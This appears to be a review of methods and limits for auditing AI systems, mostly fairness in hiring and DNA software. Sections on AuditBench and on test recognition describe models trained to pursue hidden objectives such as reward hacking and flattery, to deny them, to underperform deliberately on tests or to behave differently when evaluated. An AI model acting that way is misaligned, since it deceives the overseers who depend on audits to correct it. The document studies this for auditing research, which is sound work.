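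*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that lets the auditor stop at any point. It treats the audit as a series of bets against the claim that the system performs well enough in every sizeable group of cases. Before each bet, the auditor picks a group where the system looks weak, then draws a random case from it and checks the output.

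Suppose the claim is that the software reads at least 90% of CVs correctly in every group that makes up 5% or more of applications. The auditor suspects that the figure is 70% somewhere and starts with a stake of 1. Each result multiplies the stake by its probability under the suspicion divided by its probability under the claim:

- A correctly read CV multiplies the stake by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.
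- A misread CV multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3.

After five correct results and four mistakes, the stake is about 23. If the claim is true, the stake does not tend to grow and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore reject the claim after nine CVs, even without having planned to stop there. Zhou and colleagues call this running stake an e-process.

One test of the method used a system in which a language model extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. People had checked its output on 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% between categories. The average would have met a required accuracy of 83%, but the weakest categories would not. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the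 method could detect this failure without checking all 2,268 results. In separate simulations, an auditor given the location of the weakness in advance needed only about 15 to 25 cases.

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. Zhou and colleagues provide a second test for passes, to determine whether the auditor's strategy would eventually find a failing group. They prove that no valid test of this can give a useful answer until the auditor has used a minimum number of cases set in advance. Even then, the pass applies only to that auditor's search. In their simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a real weakness, and Zhou and colleagues warn against treating such a pass as proof that a system is reliable.

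When auditors choose which groups to sample, they deliberately look for difficult cases, so the share of mistakes in the sample does not estimate the share among all applicants. Estimating that share requires a separate random sample. Both kinds of sample require someone who can tell whether an output is correct. A reviewer can tell whether the system misread a CV, but seldom whether it was wrong to reject an applicant.

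## Controlled tests and experiments with known answers

Paired testing lets an auditor find out whether a particular detail caused a rejection, even if the auditor cannot tell whether the rejection was wrong. The auditor changes that detail, keeps the rest of the application the same and compares the two results. The test requires only black-box access.

Paired tests provide evidence about a system, but not about how often auditors reach the wrong conclusion. Researchers measure that by building systems with known faults and counting how often an audit finds them. They can't do this with a real hiring system, because nobody knows for certain how fair it is.

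### How a paired test works

Social scientists have tested human employers this way for decades. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

An auditor could test the hiring system in six steps:

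1. Take an application and remove whatever signals the applicant's group, such as the name, title and pronouns.
2. Make two copies. Give one a name common in group A and the other a name common in group B.
3. Check that the names work as signals. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, asked the models under test to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group.
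4. Submit each copy separately, with the same model version, threshold and instructions.
5. Do the same with many other applications and names, so that one unusual name cannot decide the result.
6. Submit some copies twice without changing them, to see how much the scores vary on their own.

If the system outputs only "interview" or "reject", the pairs whose two copies get different results are the informative ones. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the group A copy gets an interview, c the number in which only the group B copy does, and n the total number of pairs. The difference between the selection rates is (b − c)/n. McNemar's test, a standard check on whether chance could explain the difference, divides (|b − c| − 1)² by b + c. If neither group had an advantage, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

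### Tests of language models that screen applicants

Gao and colleagues tested 14 instruction-following language models. They used about 6,000 real US job adverts and made four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers gave each model one candidate at a time, and it output "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a telephone interview. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs.

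The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. Its acceptance rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for White names, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43. McNemar's test statistic is about 186, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four had no clear gap. Two of the nine results were no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing 14 models.

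Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five newer models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency triage. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, which chance could explain. None of the 36 planned comparisons across groups, fields and types of question showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

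Tests of different outputs can find bias in opposite directions. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models, each in two recruiting roles, to estimate the candidate's salary. The male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In the interview decisions that Gao and colleagues studied, however, ten of the twelve newer models they tested for gender bias favoured women. The two studies used different CVs and partly different models, so the contrast proves little about any one model, but it is a good reason to test the output the employer actually uses.

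*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten bias-audit tools to the same ten models. The tools all detected bias, but their rankings of the models were no more alike than random rankings. An employer choosing between two suppliers could therefore get opposite advice from auditors using different tools.

Nobody has established why newer models tend to favour groups that human employers have disadvantaged. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suspect that the cause is post-training, the later stage of training in which developers try to correct unwanted behaviour.

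### What a paired difference proves

If two copies of an application differ only in the name, and their results differ by more than repeated runs of the same copy do, then the name changed the result. This is strong evidence, and the auditor can obtain it without knowing whether the applicant was qualified, because both copies have the same qualifications.

A controlled test shows only the effect of what the auditor changed. In the salary study, the male and female versions of each CV also differed in wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on 300 CVs, using the same adjectives in both versions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was clear, it accounted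 for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap. The wording accounted for the rest, so it would have been wrong to attribute the whole gap to gender.

Auditors can also create a difference by accident. At one point, Vohra and Ravikiran's results suggested that rewording the instructions had lowered Black-named candidates' scores by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. They then noticed that the two groups had been attached to different applications. Once they compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01. When their models ranked four candidates side by side, the one listed first gained about a tenth of a position, which was as large as any demographic effect they measured. An auditor who always listed one group first would have mistaken the effect of order for an effect of group.

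A paired difference in scores changes an outcome only if it moves an applicant across the threshold. If a group B name lowers the score by two points, it affects the outcome only for applicants who would otherwise have scored just above 70. The auditor needs the distribution of real scores to work out how many people that is.

### What the absence of a difference leaves open

Suppose the hiring model ignores names completely but marks down foreign degrees. It passes 70% of qualified applicants with domestic degrees and 20% of those with foreign ones. All the qualified applicants in group A have domestic degrees, while half of the 4,000 in group B have foreign ones:

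- Group A: 6,000 × 70% = 4,200 passed, a false negative rate of 30%
- Group B: 2,000 × 70% + 2,000 × 20% = 1,800 passed, a false negative rate of 55%

These are the error rates from the first section. A paired test that swapped the names would correctly show that the names made no difference. The auditor could run a second test that changed the country of the degree, but only if they thought to check it.

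Gaebler and colleagues similarly warn about systems that delete names before scoring. In their data from 801 applicants for teaching jobs in Texas, removing names, pronouns and other obvious signals had little effect on the impact ratios. A simple statistical model could still predict the applicants' race and gender quite accurately from what remained.

A test can also be too simple to reveal bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, even though simple instructions against bias had seemed to work in earlier tests without these details.

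Finally, a disparity may be too small for the test to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this by adding disparities of known size to rankings of emergency patients. Their method estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08. The confidence interval for the smaller one ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so an auditor could not have distinguished it from no disparity.

### Simulated cities with known answers

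Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, measured the error rates of a whole audit procedure. They simulated cities of 800 residents in which each person gets a good or bad outcome from a decision system, such as one that grants loans. A protected group is concentrated in some areas. In the unfair cities, people in those areas are more likely to get a bad outcome than equally deserving people elsewhere. In the fair cities, outcomes may still cluster by area, but for reasons unrelated to the group, such as the local job market. Jafta and colleagues ran each audit on about 500 cities or more of each kind and counted its mistakes.

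The audit matches people of similar merit who live in different areas. It then measures how often the person from the area with more members of the protected group got the worse outcome. Even a fair system does not score zero, because chance produces some of these pairs. The auditor therefore has to work out what a fair system would score, and the protocol has six steps for doing so:

1. Declare which people count as comparable.
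2. Declare how much local variation a fair system may show.
3. Estimate where the protected group lives and how location affects recorded merit, without using the outcomes.
4. Calculate the disparity along with its uncertainty.
5. Compare it with what a fair system would produce in the same city.
6. Report the verdict together with the declarations behind it.

The table gives the error rates for cities in which outcomes cluster for legitimate reasons. "Known" means that the researchers gave the audit the true geography of the group and the true merit of each resident, both of which a real auditor has to estimate.

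| Version of the audit | Geography and merit | Fair cities wrongly flagged | Unfair cities missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without step 2: no local variation allowed | Known | 15.9% | 35.4% |
| With step 2: moderate local variation allowed | Known | 4.4% | 53.4% |
| Without step 5: threshold borrowed from other cities | Known | 21.0% | 31.6% |
| With step 5: threshold set for each city | Known | 6.2% | 56.2% |
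| Without step 5 | Estimated | 9.2% | 72.6% |
| With step 5 | Estimated | 3.4% | 77.6% |

Steps 2 and 5 both reduce false alarms but increase missed cases. For step 3, the study finds that estimating the geography and merit raises the share of missed cities from 56.2% to 77.6%. It gives no error rates for leaving out steps 1, 4 or 6.

Two of the cities show how a borrowed threshold, in this case 0.0441, can give the wrong result. A fair city scored 0.0468 and would have failed, although a fair system there could easily score that high. An unfair city scored 0.0405 and would have passed, although a fair system there would rarely score above 0.0396. With a threshold set for each city, the audit classified both correctly.

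Larger samples do not remove the problem. With 1,600 residents per city instead of 800, the borrowed threshold still flagged 17.8% of fair cities. An audit that allowed no local variation got worse as cities grew, wrongly flagging 11.0% of fair cities with 400 residents and 21.4% with 1,600. With more data, this audit detected variation between areas more reliably and classified it as unfair.

No calculation can settle how much local variation is legitimate. When Jafta and colleagues allowed much finer variation, the audit missed about 85% of unfair cities, because the allowed variation also covered the unfair pattern. They want the regulator to set the limit before anyone sees the outcomes, since a limit set later could be chosen to produce a particular verdict.

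The full procedure is better at confirming unfairness than at ruling it out. If half of all cities were unfair, about 87% of the cities it flagged would be unfair, but about 45% of the cities it passed would be unfair too. These figures apply to artificial cities with one population size and one degree of unfairness, so a real audit would have different rates. Few real audits include an estimate of how often they miss a fault.

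### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers have also planted faults in language models and asked auditors to find them. In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran an exercise with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was a form of reward hacking. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model instead of doing what its developers want. Four auditing teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

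An exercise like this is hard to repeat, because the teams know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, a model that plans its own steps and uses tools. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any of the guesses was right.

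The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts, which raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0% and still needed only black-box access.

Tools that read or changed the model's internal signals were less useful. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone.

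One reason is that the agent often failed to use the evidence it had. In one case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. An internal tool pointed to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have got further with the same information, so the experiment does not establish how much internal access could help the best auditors.

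Average success across all tools also depended on how the behaviour was trained into the model, ranging from 22.2% for one training method to 51.3% for another. An auditor does not know which of these models a real system resembles, so they cannot quote any one of these rates as the reliability of the audit.

### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. White-box access lets auditors see everything inside the model, including its parameters and internal signals, and retrain it. Grey-box access gives them some of this. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about how developers built and use the system, such as training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests.

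They argue against relying on black-box access alone because a system has far too many possible inputs to test in full, a limit that theorems on queries make precise. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and their guesses affect the result. With only black-box access, auditors also cannot examine the parts of a system separately, for example to see whether a filter is hiding a fault in the model behind it. A developer who knows the test can also correct the answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

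White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently, because they can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most. Outside-the-box access helps them trace a fault to its source, such as the way the training data define a "good hire".

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access provides concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than stronger access. Auditors can also query an AI system repeatedly, even before anyone uses it on real applicants.

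The two papers conflict less than the first title suggests, since the second also discusses when auditors need stronger access. An auditor can test whether a name changes the score by submitting applications, which is more direct than reading the parameters. But black-box access is a poor basis for concluding that no untested input causes a serious failure. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

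Casper and colleagues also want every audit report to state what access the auditors had. This is easy to do and would help readers whichever side they take.

### Models that recognise a test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also argues that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the system responds to a test as it would to a real case, and current language models can often tell tests from real cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined had internal signals that distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use.

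*EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a test result can be biased in either direction when a model detects that it is being tested. The model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences.

It is less clear how often models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models which mention being in a test behave much as they otherwise would. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

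An auditor needs separate evidence that a model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests. Models can recognise paired tests especially easily when the copies appear side by side. In Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment, the models ranked otherwise identical applications as ties every time, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. That figure fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality, although it was much higher if the question listed a fairness test as a possible answer.

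An auditor of the hiring system can make test applications harder to recognize by sending them through the employer's normal website, one at a time and mixed with real ones. The auditor can also compare their scores with the logged scores of similar real applicants and investigate any differences.

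## Mathematical limits on what an auditor can verify

Some limits apply to every auditor, however careful. Researchers have proved several of them, but each proof depends on assumptions. An auditor should check that the system meets those assumptions before relying on the result.

### Fairness measures that conflict

Suppose 3,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job. Half of group A are qualified, but only 30% of group B. Four quantities describe how the system treats each group:

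- The base rate, p, is the share of applicants who are qualified.
- The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of qualified applicants whom the system passes. It equals 1 minus the false negative rate.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of passed applicants who are qualified.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of unqualified applicants whom the system passes.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, pointed out that any three of these determine the fourth. For a group of N applicants:

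1. N × p applicants are qualified, and the system passes N × p × TPR of them.
2. For each qualified applicant it passes, it also passes (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. That makes N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified applicants in total.
3. The group contains N × (1 − p) unqualified applicants. Dividing the previous figure by this one gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

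The table applies this to a system with a PPV of 60% and a TPR of 70% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Qualified applicants | 1,500 | 900 |
| Qualified and passed | 1,050 | 630 |
| Unqualified applicants | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| Unqualified and passed | 700 | 420 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

With these base rates, the false positive rates must be about 47% and 20%. A more accurate system would bring them closer together, but as long as it passes any unqualified applicants, the two rates can be equal only if the PPV or the TPR differs between the groups.

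Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, the program that scores defendants for US courts. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. The developer replied that the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of defendants rated high-risk who did reoffend, was about the same for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a program with equal PPVs had to have unequal error rates.

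Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: in each group, 60% of the applicants with a score of 0.6 are qualified, and likewise for every other score.
- Qualified applicants have the same average score in both groups.
- Unqualified applicants have the same average score in both groups.

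A system can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. To see why, let m₁ be the average score of qualified applicants and m₀ that of unqualified ones. Each group's average score is then p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, and calibration makes this average equal to the base rate. Subtracting group B's equation from group A's gives:

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B) × (m₁ − m₀)

If the base rates differ between groups, the mean score of qualified applicants (m₁) must exceed that of unqualified applicants (m₀) by 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every qualified applicant must score 1 and every unqualified applicant 0. The result also applies to scores that human recruiters assign.

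The hiring system in the main example rejects 55% of the qualified applicants in one group and 30% in the other. These theorems do not justify that gap, because they concern unequal base rates, and one applicant in five is qualified in each group. An employer who attributes such a gap to the theorems needs to show that the base rates differ, but lacks the ground truth to do so.

Checking more measures does not remove the problem. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that if the two groups' data differ at all, a system can satisfy every measure on a finite list and still violate another, even when the base rates are equal. However, the theorem counts any comparison of group averages as a measure, including a comparison of average years of experience, so the violation may be one that few people would call unfair.

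Ferrara describes a more worrying case, in which a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The two effects can cancel out, leaving equal selection rates. To detect this, Ferrara trains a second model to predict each person's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. If the predictions are more accurate than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently.

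### Choosing a measure or relaxing the requirement

An auditor can report false positive rates of 47% and 20%, but the arithmetic does not determine whether those rates or some other measure should be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that someone has to work out which measure is most relevant to the application.

One approach is to choose which errors to compare by the harm they cause. *Aequitas* (2018), which describes a toolkit for bias audits, recommends comparing false positives when the decision punishes people, because a false positive then hurts someone. When the decision offers help, it recommends comparing false negatives, because the harm falls on the people the system misses. An interview is a benefit, so under this rule the auditor of the hiring system would compare false negative rates. The purpose of a score can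 change even if the score does not, since courts use some risk scores to set penalties and others to decide who needs support.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) rejects part of this rule, arguing that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves and that equalising them can harm the disadvantaged group. It would reserve the word "bias" for miscalibrated scores and inappropriate thresholds. An auditor who took this view could pass a sentencing tool that *Aequitas* would flag on the same figures.

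Another approach is to accept small differences. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate each to differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups. Many combinations of the three then became possible, provided the base rates were less than about 20 points apart.

Whether this works depends on how accurate the system is. In the example above, suppose the PPVs are 62.5% and 57.5% and the TPRs are 67.5% and 72.5%, so that each measure differs between the groups by the permitted 5 points. The false positive rates are still 17.5 points apart. But a more accurate system could have PPVs of 90% and 85% and a TPR of 70% in both groups. Its false positive rates would be 7.8% and 5.3%, a difference well within the tolerance.

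Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that would meet all three tolerances. They often found some, even when the gaps in base rates were sizeable. But for one Ukrainian school exam, they found none when comparing boys and girls, although the base rates were only 6.4 points apart. Their search used the true outcomes, so when it finds an acceptable selection, it shows that one exists, but not that anyone could train a model to find it before the outcomes are known.

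Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why accuracy helps. Their result assumes that the scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. A weighted sum of the miscalibration within groups and the gaps in average scores between them must then equal:

mean squared error × (group A's share of the qualified − group A's share of the unqualified)

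In the example, group A makes up 62.5% of qualified applicants and 41.7% of unqualified ones, a difference of 0.208. With a mean squared error of 0.20, the total is about 0.042, and halving the error halves the total. Changing the model without making it more accurate only moves unfairness from one measure to another. The total can understate the unfairness because violations in opposite directions offset each other.

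All of these results treat people's behaviour as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) argues that an organisation can overcome the conflict by changing the stakes of the decision, because people adjust their behaviour to those stakes. An auditor can suggest changing the stakes but has no power to change them.

### What a finite number of answers leaves open

With black-box access, an auditor learns how the system treats the applications they submit. Any model that gives the same answers to those applications could be the one under audit, however it treats other applications.

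An auditor can estimate the gap in selection rates between groups without assuming anything about the model, by submitting applications drawn at random from each group. Yan and Zhang (2022) note in *Active Fairness Auditing* that the number of applications needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. At 95% confidence, an estimate within 5 percentage points takes at most about 770 applications per group, and an estimate within 1 point takes about 19,200.

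The estimate describes the model in use at the time of the audit. Suppose the auditor tests 10,000 of group B's 20,000 applications and finds that the system passes 15% of them. The company then switches to a model that gives the same results for those 10,000 but may treat the rest differently. The new model would match the auditor's records whether it rejected all the untested applications, which would make group B's overall selection rate 7.5%, or passed them all, which would make it 57.5%.

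Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate would survive any such switch. Their method requires the auditor to know what kind of model the company uses and how applications are distributed in each group:

1. Start with every model of that kind.
2. Submit the application whose answer will leave the least work to do in the worst case.
3. Discard every model that disagrees with the answer.
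4. Repeat until the remaining models all have nearly the same gap in selection rates, then report the middle of their range.

The estimate still holds if the company later switches to another model of the same kind that gives the same answers. Choosing the best question in step 2 takes too much computation in general, so Yan and Zhang also give a faster approximate method.

How many questions the auditor saves depends on the kind of model. Suppose the auditor knows that the system passes everyone above some cut-off between 1 and 1,000 on an aptitude test. The auditor can find the cut-off in ten questions by halving the range each time, then calculate both selection rates from the groups' test scores. A linear model, which compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, takes roughly one such search per feature. If the features are normally distributed in each group, a model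 with 20 features would take several hundred questions per group, compared with 19,200 for random sampling at the same precision.

This advantage disappears for models flexible enough to fit almost any pattern of answers, because an auditor can infer little about the rest of the answers from a few of them. Large neural networks are the models most likely to be this flexible. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proves that, for models this flexible, no way of choosing questions protects against manipulation better than random sampling. It concludes that regulators need more than black-box access.

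An auditor can sometimes measure disparities between groups without identifying the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) extends the theory to any number of groups. Its auditor asks for comparisons between members of different groups and learns only the pattern of disparities. In the paper's experiments, the estimates could be accurate while several different models still fitted the answers. This helps a company that wants to protect its model, but an accurate estimate of the disparities also leaves much of the model's behaviour unknown.

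### Whether a less discriminatory model exists

Auditors may also need to find out whether the company could have used a less discriminatory system. Under US employment law, if a claimant shows that a hiring practice disadvantages a group and the employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, the claimant must then prove that a less discriminatory alternative would have met that need.

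Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, point out that most claimants cannot afford to train a rival to a large commercial model. Finding the least discriminatory alternative is also NP-hard, according to a proof they cite, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They therefore propose estimating whether a better model exists without building it:

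1. The claimant obtains a small sample of the training and test data, the size of the disputed model and the amount of data used to train it.
2. The claimant trains several small models, each with a different penalty for unequal selection rates.
3. The claimant plots each model's prediction error against its gap in selection rates. The best models trace a frontier, the lowest error achievable at each gap.
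4. The claimant fits a formula with seven constants to the frontier, for which seven small models can be enough.
5. The claimant enters the disputed model's size and amount of training data into the formula to predict the frontier for models on that scale.

If the disputed model has a 5-point gap and the predicted frontier has a 2-point gap at the same error, that would be evidence that the company could have reduced the gap by 3 points without losing accuracy.

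The formula covers only one measure of fairness, the gap in selection rates, and one measure of performance. It assumes that group membership shifts the outcome in a simple way and that the best models fit both groups' data similarly. Cen and colleagues tested it on 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features. They ran each of 100 penalty settings three times, which produced many more models than the minimum of seven. The formula's predictions matched the results well, even though the data did not meet one of its assumptions.

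Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative, because the claimant's own models will rarely be the best possible. That is less reassuring about the extrapolation, because they also found that several sets of constants could fit the same points. The method has not yet been tested on real hiring data, and they cannot say whether a court would accept its results.

### When the company knows the questions

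A company that can tell which inputs come from an auditor can give answers that do not represent how its system treats everyone else.

An auditor can leave the test unannounced, hide the questions among real applications, and compare the answers with what they already know. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who holds a set of cases with known correct answers. A company that alters its answers to look fair will usually get some of these cases wrong, so too many mistakes suggest manipulation.

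The auditor has to keep its dataset secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a company knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can always choose answers that look both plausible and fair. A public benchmark therefore gives no protection in this setting.

A secret dataset helps an auditor detect manipulated answers, but often not enough. One study trained models to recognise features in celebrity photos and to predict employment from US census data, then altered the models' answers with standard techniques for reducing bias. The altered answers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As the number of test cases rose from 100 to 5,000, the gap a company could hide without detection fell to zero for smile recognition, but not for the other tasks.

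Smiles are easy to recognise, so even a few extra mistakes look suspicious. On harder tasks, honest companies' models also make many mistakes, so a dishonest company's extra mistakes are harder to detect. Hiring is probably one of these harder tasks, and an auditor would struggle to collect correct answers about who deserved an interview.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can prevent a company from changing its model in response to the auditor's questions. Before the audit, the company publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model and a secret random number. The code does not reveal the model, and the company cannot later find a different model that matches it. If the company also proves that its answers came from the committed model, it can no longer tailor them to the audit.

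It can do so with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a system of this kind, called OATH. For the hiring supplier, a simplified version would work like this:

1. The supplier commits to its model and to a dataset of past applications with each applicant's group.
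2. The supplier and the auditor agree on a measure and a limit, for example a gap in selection rates of at most 6 percentage points.
3. The supplier privately runs the model on the dataset and calculates the gap.
4. The supplier generates a proof that the committed model produced these outputs and that the gap is within the limit.
5. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the model's parameters or the applications.

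In OATH, the supplier adjusts the model's thresholds, then proves that the gap is no larger than the one a specified adjustment procedure would have produced.

The certified statement is precise, and its wording shows what it leaves open:

| | What the proof certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The gap on the committed dataset | Whether the applications are genuine and typical, and the group labels correct |
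| Deployment | The committed model produced the outputs | Whether the employer uses that model, with the same threshold and software |
| Measure | The agreed gap is within the limit | Whether the measure captures the harm that matters |

A dishonest supplier could fill the dataset with unusually strong applicants from group B. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the applications, as long as the supplier commits to its model first. The supplier can then safely be shown the applications, because it can no longer change the model.

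*FairZK* (2025) calculates a fairness measure from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, rather than from a particular dataset, so the auditor still has to know that the summary is accurate. It produced a proof in 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters, whereas large language models have billions. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) also lets the public verify a model's fairness while the model stays confidential, but its certification method was designed for fully connected neural networks, a relatively simple type.

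To cover deployment, the employer could attach a proof to every real decision, showing that the committed model produced the score and that the threshold was 70. These proofs would still not show whether the software misread the CV before the model scored it, or whether a recruiter overruled the result afterwards.

People must still choose which measure a cryptographic proof covers. The supplier in the main example could prove that the gap in selection rates is below 6 points without revealing group B's much higher false negative rate. A proof about that error rate would need a dataset that records who was qualified, and somebody would first have to establish that those records were correct.

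## What happened when audits were required by a standard or a law

Rules require audits of the software that US crime laboratories use to analyse DNA, the tools that New York City employers use to hire, and very large online platforms in the European Union. Researchers who compared published DNA and hiring audits with the aims of the rules that required them found that an audit could satisfy the rule and still omit what a judge or a job applicant most needed to know.

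### ASB 018 and DNA software

A DNA sample from a crime scene often contains a mixture from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how well a suspect's profile fits the mixture. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. A ratio of 1,000 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and a ratio of 0.001 is evidence that they did not.

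Before a laboratory uses the software in criminal cases, it tests the software on samples from known contributors. This internal validation should establish which kinds of sample the software can handle. In *US v. Ortiz* and *US v. Johnston*, federal judges excluded likelihood ratios because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. In *US v. Anderson*, the court treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

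One of those standards is ASB 018, which the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared it with five public validation reports from 2016 to 2024. They first read each requirement as permissively as they could, and all five reports passed. They then worked out the standard's goals from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and found that the reports fell short at every stage of the audit:

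| Stage | Goal of the standard | Example from the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with the analyst who uses it | Two laboratories entered the true number of contributors, which analysts have to estimate in real cases |
| Criteria | State in advance what performance is acceptable | All five expected ratios for true contributors to be "high", a term open to interpretation |
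| Testing | Measure performance on varied samples | All five measured accuracy only on one-person samples, which are among the easiest |
| Judgement | Decide which errors are unacceptable and limit use accordingly | None used observed errors to rule out any type of sample |
| Communication | Let outsiders check and repeat the work | Reports described the samples as "varying" without giving full ranges |

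Analysts often get the number of contributors wrong, so a laboratory that takes the shortcut of testing the software with the true number leaves out an error that remains in its casework. When New York City's medical examiner tested the software with analysts' own estimates, the analysts had underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then missed several true contributors.

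The laboratories also explained errors away. The medical examiner's 2016 report described false positives, in which the software linked a sample to someone who had not contributed to it, as "not a failure" of the program. Its 2021 report argued that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain odd results, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do. After several false negatives, Colorado's report only advised caution. Some laboratories reported ratios within a set range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, as inconclusive. This keeps weak results out of court but does not exclude a false positive with a ratio of a million.

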